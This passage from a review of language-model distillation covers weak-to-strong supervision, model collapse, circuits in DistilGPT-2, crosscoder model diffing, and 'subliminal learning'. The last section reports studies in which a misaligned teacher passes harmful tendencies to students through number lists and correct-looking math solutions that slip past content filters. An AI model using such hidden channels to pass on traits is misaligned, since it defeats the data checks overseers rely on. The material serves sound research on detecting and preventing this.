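Some cases in which students outperform their teachers may be less impressive than they look. On photographs of cars, the distilled student scored 74% and its teacher 55%. But the teacher's score was measured on new photographs, while the student learned from the teacher's answers to photographs the teacher had trained on. Those answers were probably far more accurate, in which case the student was learning from mostly correct labels. An experiment by Stanton and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Students that learned from the teacher's own training photographs were more accurate, and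 less faithful to the teacher, than students that learned from photographs the teacher had not seen. Before crediting a student with correcting its teacher, a researcher should check how accurate the teacher was on the examples it labelled.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A student can also bring knowledge of its own. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the usual order of sizes to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they trained a small language model on true labels, let it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those. For comparison they trained the same large model on true labels. Their measure was

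performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (large model with true labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

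These students also showed something like teacher hacking, more than a year before the term was introduced. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires true labels. The students clearly copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

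In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 if it can't represent the teachers' largest mistake and 6 if it can. How much error a student inherits therefore depends on the kind of mistakes its teachers make as well as on their accuracy.

Burns and colleagues suggest that the teacher mostly elicits what the student learned in pretraining. They also warn that the method may look better than it is, because the pretraining text contained human answers to similar tasks. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) followed up this work in *Trust Functions*, which gives figures for each step. They used labelled examples from the same or a related data set to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's activations, whether each of the teacher's answers was correct. They then kept only the answers rated most likely to be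 correct. The table gives the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student whose teacher had 0.6 billion parameters.

| | General-knowledge questions | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| Student before this training | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Student after random teacher answers | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student after trusted teacher answers | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Student after true answers | 87.0% | 39.9% |

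On general knowledge, the student was far ahead of its teacher before it had seen any of the teacher's answers, so a feature for a scientific fact in the finished student would almost certainly come from pretraining. The chess column is harder to interpret. The untrained student's zero doesn't show what it knew about chess, because it may only mean that the student didn't answer in the required form. But training on answers from a teacher that solved 7% of the puzzles worked nearly as well as training on the true answers, which suggests that the training mainly drew out existing ability or averaged away the teacher's errors.

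The chess experiment also separates the effect of choosing examples from the effect of the teacher's answers. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, which was 3.7 points higher than with randomly chosen puzzles and official solutions. The trusted puzzles tended to be easier. Using the teacher's moves added only another 0.5 points. A chess engine rated some of those moves stronger than the official ones.

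### Students that become teachers

A student's outputs can train another student, and so on. If each generation learns only from the one before it, the models lose rare cases first and eventually most of their variety, which researchers call model collapse.

A normal distribution shows how this happens without any mistake in the method. Let the truth have variance 1. The first model estimates the mean and variance from 100 real measurements, the second from 100 numbers drawn from the first model, and so on. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is on average 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 of the variance it should be. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

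0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance at 1, but only because a few chains widen greatly. The typical chain's variance still shrinks to about 0.36.

With the standard estimate, the centre also drifts, and after 100 rounds its expected squared distance from the true mean is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. The final model is usually too narrow and centred in the wrong place, and inspecting it can't show which way the centre drifted.

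*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports a corresponding result for language models. A chain without real data ends with all the probability on one outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. A chain that began with the teacher in the Canberra example would have a 70% chance of ending with a model that always answers "Canberra" and a 25% chance of ending with one that always answers "Sydney".

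Fresh real data greatly changes the result. If ten of the 100 numbers in every round are new real measurements, the expected variance of the normal distribution settles at about 0.95. If each round instead adds 100 generated numbers to all the earlier data, including the original measurements, the expected variance never falls below 0.98.

For large models, Xie and Hu similarly advise keeping real data in every round, adding generated data to it instead of replacing it, and recording where each item came from. They also suggest limits on the generated share, including 60–90% for low-risk creative work, 30–50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% or less for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They cite no experiments for these figures. Elsewhere they report that the safe share depends on the task and that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse, so the limits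 are rules of thumb at best.

A chain can even improve if it receives enough information from outside. Uzunoğlu and colleagues passed chess puzzles up through a series of Qwen3 models, with each student becoming the teacher of a larger one. The last student solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. The outside information came from labelled puzzles, through the networks that filtered the answers, and from each new student's own pretraining. Without the filter, the chain still gained one percentage point over direct training (39.1% against 38.1%), so the larger pretrained students were probably enough to prevent a decline over so few steps.

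## What changes inside a model when it is distilled

Experiments on outputs can measure how many of its teacher's mistakes a student copies, but they don't show where a particular feature or circuit came from. Comparing the student's internals with the teacher's doesn't settle this alone, because a circuit found in both could have come from the teacher's outputs, the training text, or the student's initial weights. The decisive control would be a second student with the same starting weights and the same text, trained on the real next words without a teacher. Most comparisons published so far lack this control, though a few come close.

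### Two circuits in DistilGPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is one of the language models that interpretability researchers have studied most. Hugging Face distilled its smallest version into DistilGPT-2. The teacher has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, the student has 6 layers and 82 million, and every layer in both has 12 attention heads. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked in the student for two circuits that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2.

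The first circuit completes prompts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". In GPT-2, some attention heads detect that one name occurs twice, others suppress attention to that name, and "name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 (counting from zero) copy the remaining name to the output. GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of 1,000 prompts. DistilGPT-2 did so in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but have not tested, that the student favours whichever name it has seen more often. Some of DistilGPT-2's heads had attention patterns similar to a name mover's, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none of them attended more to the right name than to the wrong one.

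The second circuit compares years. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a sensible continuation is a number above 32. GPT-2 gave such numbers a total probability of 0.855, and the student gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. GPT-2 relies on head 1 of layer 9 for this. The student has no layer 9, but head 1 of its layer 4 attends to almost the same words, with an average correlation of 0.945.

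This measure is lenient, since any ending from 05 to 99 counts as correct after 1804. But the student does use the first year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka gave each model an altered prompt and restored the output of one early head to what it had been on the original prompt. This recovered 52% of the lost probability in the student and 61% in GPT-2.

A general test would not have revealed that the student had kept one skill and lost another. The student still writes fluently, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, is about 50% higher than GPT-2's. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into six layers. They studied only two circuits and one student, so this is a conjecture, and the way Hugging Face built the student suggests a different explanation.

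### Copied layers

Hugging Face initialised DistilGPT-2 with every other layer of GPT-2, rather than with random weights, and then trained it on GPT-2's soft labels together with the actual next tokens. A head that seems to have moved from layer 9 in GPT-2 to layer 4 in DistilGPT-2 may therefore have been in layer 4 before training began.

Haskins and Adams (*Distilled Circuits*, 2025) report results that support this, although they interpret the results differently. They gave both models prompts containing a counting sequence ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." and so on) and asked for the next number. To find the circuit, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its average on scrambled prompts. They kept the components whose replacement reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%, then matched heads that had the same function in the two models.

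| Job | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 | Change when ablated, GPT-2 | Change when ablated, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | none found | −28% | – |
| Detects numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | −33% | −88% |
| Moves numbers to the last word | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | −42% | −73% |
| Computes the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | −35% | −78% |

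In all three matched pairs, the student's head has the same number within its layer as the teacher's. If training had built these heads from scratch, each would have had a one in twelve chance of matching, and all three would have matched about once in 1,728 cases. The layers also line up as they would if Hugging Face had copied roughly every other one, with teacher layers 4, 7 and 9 becoming student layers 2, 3 and 4. The pair in the last row is the one Faumi and Sumanathilaka found for comparing years. Most likely, then, Hugging Face copied this head into layer 4 and training preserved it, rather than the head migrating there.

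The student may also lack some of GPT-2's components because their layers were never copied into it. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart in the student for the head for repeated items or for a component that slightly worsened GPT-2's answers. They suggest that distillation discards unimportant or unhelpful functions, but the two components were in layers 1 and 8, which don't fit the pattern of copied layers.

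The same pattern counts against the idea that the name circuit was too deep for the student. Two of GPT-2's name movers are in layer 9, alongside the head that compares years. If Hugging Face copied that layer, the student started with all three heads, but only the year-comparing head still works. Training may have overwritten the name movers, or they may have depended on heads in layers that Hugging Face left out.

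Training did change some things. GPT-2's layers also contain feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and the block in the student's layer 4 resembles those in both layer 9 and layer 10 of GPT-2 (cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69). Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two. They also matched two heads between Google's BERT model and its student DistilBERT. Both heads are in layer 4 of BERT, but their counterparts are in layers 0 and 1 of DistilBERT, and only one has the same head number as its counterpart. Copying a whole layer would have kept the two heads together, so copying probably doesn't explain every similarity between a student and its teacher.

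As the table shows, DistilGPT-2 depends far more on single heads than GPT-2 does. Haskins and Adams found the same tendency in DistilBERT and in a 4-billion-parameter student made by removing half the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling. They attribute it to the smaller number of parameters, which leaves less room for backup components. If they are right, a six-layer GPT-2 trained without a teacher should be as fragile as DistilGPT-2, but they didn't train one, so their results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of distillation.

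They also propose a score for how closely two models' internals match on a task. For each matched pair of components, it multiplies their similarity by how closely their importance agrees, then averages the results. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.95 on number sequences, but they also score 0.92 on the name task, which the student can't do. GPT-2 and DistilBERT score 0.77 on number sequences, even though DistilBERT is not GPT-2's student and has a different architecture. So most of the 0.95 would probably be there without distillation, and copied layers could account for much of the rest.

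### How a crosscoder assigns features to models

To compare circuits, researchers need one that somebody has already mapped. A crosscoder doesn't have this requirement. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method. Two models, A and B, read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths f1, f2 and so on, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs each model's activations from this list. Feature j has one direction for A, written dA_j, and another for B, written dB_j, and the reconstruction of A is the sum of f_j·dA_j over all features plus a constant. Training minimises

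(error in A)² + (error in B)² + λ Σ f_j (‖dA_j‖ + ‖dB_j‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. The last term is a penalty that keeps most features inactive, and λ sets its strength. Afterwards, the researcher calculates B's share of each feature, ‖dB‖ / (‖dA‖ + ‖dB‖). A share of about 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a share near 1 suggests that only B has it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. One is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a true length of 1 in B and 0.15 in A, with f = 1 and λ = 0.4. For a true length c, the crosscoder chooses the length d that minimises

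(c − d)² + 0.4·d.

The answer is d = c − 0.2, or zero if c is below 0.2. B's length becomes 0.8 and A's becomes 0, so B's share is 1. The feature seems absent from A, although it is only weaker there.

The other problem occurs even when a feature is equally strong in both models. If its length is 1 in each, a single shared entry has a penalty of 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. Two separate entries, one used only for A and one only for B, have a combined penalty of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may record one concept twice, once as exclusive to A and once as exclusive to B.

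Minder and colleagues then looked for these errors in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It had 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat version. For each, they measured how well a rescaled copy of the chat model's direction could explain the base model's activations. Most of the features had one problem or the other. They largely solved both with a different rule, called BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalise length. Two separate features use up two of those places and a shared feature uses only one, so training favours shared features. The chat-only features that remained included some for refusing requests and one for false information.

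Shrinkage is a particular problem for research on distillation. A student often starts from a general model that already has a weak version of some feature, and training on the teacher's answers strengthens it. The original kind of crosscoder can make the strengthened feature look new. Features that seem exclusive to one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tended to fire often and on unrelated things.

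### Students of reasoning models

Baek and Tegmark used the original penalty to compare DeepSeek's students of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with the Qwen models they had started from. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features. Most were shared, and features became exponentially rarer the more they belonged to only one of the two models. The features most specific to the students included some for self-correction and for checking an answer. Adding one feature's direction to a student's activations could make it check its answer to "What is 5-1?" repeatedly, while adding another's made it reach a conclusion sooner. The average share was highest for the largest student, which they take as a sign that larger students may develop more features of their own.

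These steering experiments and the ablations are good evidence that the students use the features. The evidence that the features are new is weaker, because shrinkage could produce the same pattern. Half of the text used to train the crosscoders was also R1's own reasoning, so more of the dictionary could represent R1's habits than if the text had been ordinary. The comparison included neither R1 nor a Qwen model trained on human solutions. Baek and Tegmark can therefore say that training on R1's answers changed the students, but they can't say whether training on anyone else's worked solutions would have changed them in the same way.

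Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, trained a similar crosscoder on DeepSeek's Llama student and its base model. They selected the 50 features that most increased the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most reduced it. Many features in both groups were shared with the base model, though the researchers warn that this sorting is imperfect. They then steered the student with four of the features, one at a time, on 100 mathematics problems. Three of the features made answers 21–39% longer, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original 81%. With the fourth, accuracy fell to 61%. The extra deliberation looks more like a habit of style than a mathematical skill, because it lengthened answers without improving them. However, the researchers steered only the first 100 tokens of each answer, and the student could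 already solve most of the problems.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Mismatch Matters*, came closer to a controlled experiment. The researchers trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student further on one set of mathematics problems, using on-policy distillation with three teachers. One teacher was a version of the same student that had undergone reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers instead of from a teacher. The other two had 7 billion parameters. For each teacher, the researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder jointly on three models: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher.

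A crosscoder calculates one strength per feature for all its models together, so it can't show which model made a feature fire. Yu and colleagues worked around this by running the crosscoder twice with the same teacher input. In one run they fed the original student's activations into both student inputs, and in the other they fed the distilled student's activations into both. Any difference in which features fired must then have come from the student.

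They found no new features in any of the three distilled students. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mainly their own, and the student's share of these was 0.19 before and after distillation. At least 98.2% of the student's frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The few larger changes often brought the student closer to its teacher. Compared with the original student, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the student distilled from the reward-trained teacher and 34% less often in the teacher itself. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher.

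The student and the problems stayed the same, so this was in effect a teacher swap. When the teacher was DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the 50 features that changed most were for words like "Wait". The drop in "Wait" therefore seems to come from the reward-trained teacher rather than the problems or the method. The contrast is weaker than it could be because the 7-billion-parameter teacher shifted the student's probabilities, measured by divergence, only about a tenth as much as the reward-trained teacher did.

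The reward-trained teacher is also a partial control. It started as the same model as the student and came to use "Wait" less without imitating another model. A researcher who examined only the finished models would see the same change in both and could not tell which had learned it from rewards and which from a teacher.

The choice of models may partly explain the absence of new features. The student and its teacher, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, had both already been trained on R1's answers, so they probably shared most of their features from the start. Yu and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues found many new features after training a model on solutions from a separate, stronger one.

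A student can also improve without gaining any features. Yu and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The student averaged 17.6% on mathematics competitions after on-policy distillation alone, and 22.0% if it first trained on solutions written by the teacher. This extra step added no features but changed how strongly existing ones fired. The researchers then added those changes to the activations of a student that had skipped the step. In fresh runs, this raised its score from 18.6% to 21.3%, while applying the same changes to the wrong features lowered it to 15.9%. A researcher who compared only which features the two students had would have missed most of what the extra step taught.

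### Training a student to match its teacher's components

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, trained students to imitate a teacher's internals as well as its answers. The main task was tracking objects, such as completing "The coin is in Box B and the map is in Box D. Box B contains the" with "coin". The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on arithmetic, which earlier research had found to strengthen the circuit for this task. The students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers ablated each head in the circuit, measured the loss in accuracy, and paired each student head with the teacher head whose ablation had the most similar effect. They then added a term to the training objective that rewarded similarity between paired heads.

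Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures this similarity. It calculates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two models' sets of similarities. It can also compare parts of models. The score is 1 if the two sets agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, and the method works even when the models differ in size. The table gives results for the smaller student.

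| | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Answers and paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Share of attention on the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with the importance of the teacher's heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on the teacher's answers alone barely made the heads more alike. This agrees with the theoretical result that two models can have similar outputs and different internals. So when a student trained in the ordinary way shares a mechanism with its teacher, the similarity may well have existed before distillation.

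Matching the heads improved accuracy too. The larger student's accuracy rose from 72% to 78% with ordinary distillation and to 82% with paired heads. Pairing the heads at random reduced it to 63%. But when Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic data without a teacher, it scored 83%, so the student evidently didn't need the teacher's circuit to become this accurate.

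This directly trained model is close to a decisive control, but the researchers left it out of their comparison of heads. A CKA of about 0.7 with the teacher would suggest that arithmetic training tends to produce this mechanism in Llama models with or without a teacher, while about 0.4 would suggest that the students resemble the teacher because they were distilled from it.

### Do shared features reflect the world?

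A feature that a student got from its teacher may still describe the world accurately. The best argument for this is that models trained separately often end up with similar internals. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve, even if they differ in architecture and training data, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes images and text as projections of one underlying reality. On this view, a feature that a student shares with its teacher would probably have developed in any good model.

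*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides some of the strongest evidence so far that two models can organise objects similarly without either learning from the other. For each word, it calculated the direction in a language model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later. It did the same for the categories of an image classifier trained on labelled photographs and no text. A single rotation, fitted using only some of the words, roughly aligned the two sets of directions, including those for words and categories left out of the fitting. Rotating the language model's direction for an object into the classifier raised the classifier's score for that object above almost all the others. The two models therefore also use these directions in similar ways.

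However, some similarity between models has nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured an average CKA of 0.86 between language models with random weights and only 0.61 between trained ones. Evidently, similar architectures can produce a high score without any training when they process the same text. This makes Faumi and Sumanathilaka's average of 0.92 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 less impressive, although the two studies used different models and texts.

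For this reason, similarity scores need a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrated them against scores for randomly paired inputs. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), studies of the same trained models have reached competing conclusions about what the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree on what the models are converging towards.

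Models may be converging on patterns in their training text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), words on related topics reliably had similar activations in three of the four language models tested, but synonyms that look different did so in only one. According to the paper, this is more consistent with models learning which words tend to occur together than with a deeper convergence on meaning.

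In the river example, a thousand students of a teacher that ignores snowmelt would all have the weights (1.5, 0). Their agreement would be no more evidence about the river than a single student. An unrelated teacher would agree too if it also had only rainfall records. Similarly, if many people write as though Sydney were the capital of Australia, language models trained separately on web text may all give Sydney too much probability. These models may also share a teacher, through model-written answers on web pages.

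The image classifier is better evidence because it shared no text with the language model. But people took the photographs and chose the categories, so the agreement could partly reflect how people classify objects. The agreement also concerns things that can appear in a photograph, so it provides little evidence about a feature such as backtracking.

A feature shared by two models is stronger evidence about the world when the models are more independent. If a student's feature also appears in a model with a different teacher, training data and starting weights, it is probably not an artifact of the student's teacher. Its absence from that model would be weaker evidence that it is an artifact, because the other model might lack the data or the size to learn something true.

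## How traits pass through unrelated data

R1's students learned to write "Wait" from answers full of the word, but a student can also pick up a trait from data that never mention it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated and named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, a language model that favours owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to favour owls too. A researcher who found an owl feature in the second model would probably search its training data for owls and find none.

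### Owls and numbers

The experiment uses two copies of one language model. Researchers tell the first copy, the teacher, that it loves owls, using a system prompt, which is an instruction that precedes every conversation. They then ask it thousands of times to continue a short list of numbers, with different numbers each time. They discard any answer that isn't purely a list of numbers in the required format. They train the second copy, which never receives the owl prompt, on the remaining lists, then ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

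The journal *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The comparison is needed because training on thousands of number lists might by itself change how a model talks about animals.

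Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references in the lists. They asked language models to classify the lists, put examples into a model's prompt to see if it could identify the trait, and read many of the lists themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the favourite animal, even though training on the lists changes a model.

Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about mathematics. In one reasoning experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code. They had it write out solutions to mathematics problems and kept only those that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A filter that keeps only correct answers, like the one DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning, would not prevent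 this. Misalignment also passed through number lists from which the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The transfer usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same checkpoint. If the numbers had contained some ordinary clue about owls, a different model should have been able to use it, so the failures suggest that the numbers carry a pattern specific to one set of weights.

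### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs.

To see why, suppose a model has two outputs, an owl score and a score for writing a particular number, and both depend on the same weights. Let u be the direction in which changing the weights raises the owl score fastest, and let v be the corresponding direction for the number score. The dot product u·v measures how strongly the two outputs are coupled.

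Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights by a small step ε·u. This changes its number score by ε·(u·v), although nobody trained it on numbers. The student is still at the starting weights and now trains to match the teacher's number score. It is off by ε·(u·v), so gradient descent with learning rate η moves its weights by η·ε·(u·v)·v. The student's owl score therefore changes by

η·ε·(u·v)².

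The coupling between owls and numbers enters twice, first when owl training shifts the teacher's numbers and again when training on those numbers shifts the student's owl score. The change in the student's owl score therefore depends on the square of the coupling, which can't be negative, so training on the numbers can't lower that score. If the coupling is negative, owl training lowers the teacher's number score, the student copies the drop, and the student's owl score still rises.

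A student that starts from different weights than the teacher has its own directions, u′ and v′. The teacher's owl training then adds η·ε·(u·v)·(u′·v′) to the student's owl score, and this term can be positive or negative. If the couplings u·v and u′·v′ are accidents of each model's weights, the terms from many different numbers will tend to cancel.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result for networks with many outputs, with a matrix multiplied by its own transpose in place of the square. They also show that the symmetry holds only partly once the teacher and student take many steps. The theorem guarantees only a direction of movement, not how far the student will go or which of the teacher's traits will be noticeable in it.

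The numbers resemble an encrypted message, with the starting weights as the key. This affects the data-processing inequality through its extra term, I(W; S | D), which measures the information about W that a signal S from outside the chain adds to the teacher's outputs D. Random starting weights add none if the teacher and student draw them separately. If the two models share starting weights, those weights alone still carry no information about whether the teacher was trained to like owls, but combined with the numbers they can reveal it.

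### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has one output for each digit and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on labelled images using only the digit outputs, but its extra outputs also changed because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised real digits far better than chance.

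The theorem covers one small step, whereas this student takes about 300. To test whether the same explanation holds throughout training, Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. The students averaged 55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. At each step, the researchers compared the direction in which the noise images pushed the weights with the direction that would most improve digit recognition. The two agreed on 78% of the steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular.

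That slight agreement caused the learning. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, yet the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as closely as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher equally well on their training task when only one has learned to read digits. A milder remedy, which penalised the student for moving away from its starting behaviour early in training, only reduced accuracy to 49%.

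Li, Ying and colleagues explain that noise works better than real images here because it activates all of the network's hidden dimensions, so it is more likely to reach the ones that digits use. The number of extra outputs limits how much can pass to the student, because each output gives it only one view of the teacher's hidden layers.

The features this student inherited are true of the world, since they distinguish real 3s from real 8s. A feature can therefore be accurate even if the student trained on unrelated data, provided the teacher learned it from relevant data.

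### Which tokens carry the trait

The theorem shows that unrelated outputs can be coupled, but it doesn't identify the couplings in a language model. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that the couplings are between individual tokens. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only thousands of dimensions, so some tokens have to overlap. Raising the probability of one token then raises the probability of those it overlaps with. On this account, a teacher that favours "owl" writes the coupled numbers slightly more often, and the student learns to do the same, which raises its probability of "owl".

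To find the coupled numbers, the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls and looked for numbers whose probability went up, such as 087. They then removed the instruction about owls and told the model that it loved the number 087. "Owl", which had started at a probability of 1%, became one of the five most likely answers to a question about the model's favourite animal. Telling the model that it loved 23 raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, and training on number lists worked for 7. Both methods succeeded with bears, cats and penguins and failed with bulls, dogs and lions. The coupled numbers were also unusually common in the original study's data sets for the corresponding animals.

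But coupled tokens explain only part of the effect. Zur and colleagues expected these tokens to have low probabilities, yet when they excluded tokens with a probability below 5% as the teacher wrote its lists, the success rate only fell from 60% to about 28%. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling numbers between answers greatly reduced the transfer, even though shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears overall. Readers of Zur and colleagues' post added that the overlap isn't inevitable, because thousands of dimensions leave room for tens of thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

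Number frequencies seem to matter more in some models than in others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with an independent random draw at those frequencies, so the order of the numbers carried no information. The new lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo models.

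Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still transferred when students trained only on tokens without the proposed coupling. According to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different favourites would write different things. Suppose an owl teacher and a cat teacher would both continue a list with 285 and 574, but the owl teacher would then write 384 and the cat teacher 391. The third number is a divergence token. Only a small fraction of tokens are divergence tokens, but the student learns most of its teacher's preference from them. This also helps explain the shuffling result, because a number that sets one teacher apart in one context may be unremarkable in another.

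Some of these links could have a source in the world. A reader of Zur and colleagues' post pointed out that several chatbots associate the number 121 with owls, perhaps because plate 121 of a book of American birds from 1827 shows a snowy owl. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether such meaningful links explain the transfer. They added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then used each noisy model as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on associations learned from text, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental structure in the weights carries much of the signal, though they acknowledge that it may not be the main carrier in the original models.

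### Many weak correlations

Divergence tokens locate the signal but leave open how a change in the student's numbers could change its opinion of owls. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a general account based on an approximate regularity in language models. Let P(r | s, p) be the probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under system prompt s. They represent each system prompt by a vector φ(s) and each pair of prompt and response by a vector ψ(p, r), such that

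log P(r | s, p) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r).

This amounts to saying that an enormous table of log-probabilities, with a row for every system prompt and a column for every prompt and response, is close to one of much lower rank. Vectors with about 10,000 dimensions reproduce it well. Let v = φ(owl) − φ(none) be the difference that the owl prompt makes. Then

log P(r | owl, p) − log P(r | none, p) ≈ v·ψ(p, r).

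Shetty (2026) applies the formula to the owl experiment in a lecture on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The teacher wrote its lists under the owl prompt, so the lists tend to be more probable with the prompt than without it. Averaged over the teacher's possible responses, the left-hand side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The lists' vectors therefore point slightly along v on average. Training the student without a system prompt raises φ(none)·ψ for every list. If training mostly changes φ and leaves ψ nearly fixed, as Shetty assumes, it pushes φ(none) towards φ(owl), and the student starts to behave as if it had received the owl prompt.

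Each push can be tiny because many pushes in the same direction add up. Suppose each of 10,000 lists pushes the student by 0.05 along v and by either +1 or −1, at random, along one other direction. The pushes along v add up to 500. Those along the other direction mostly cancel, leaving a total of around +100 or −100.

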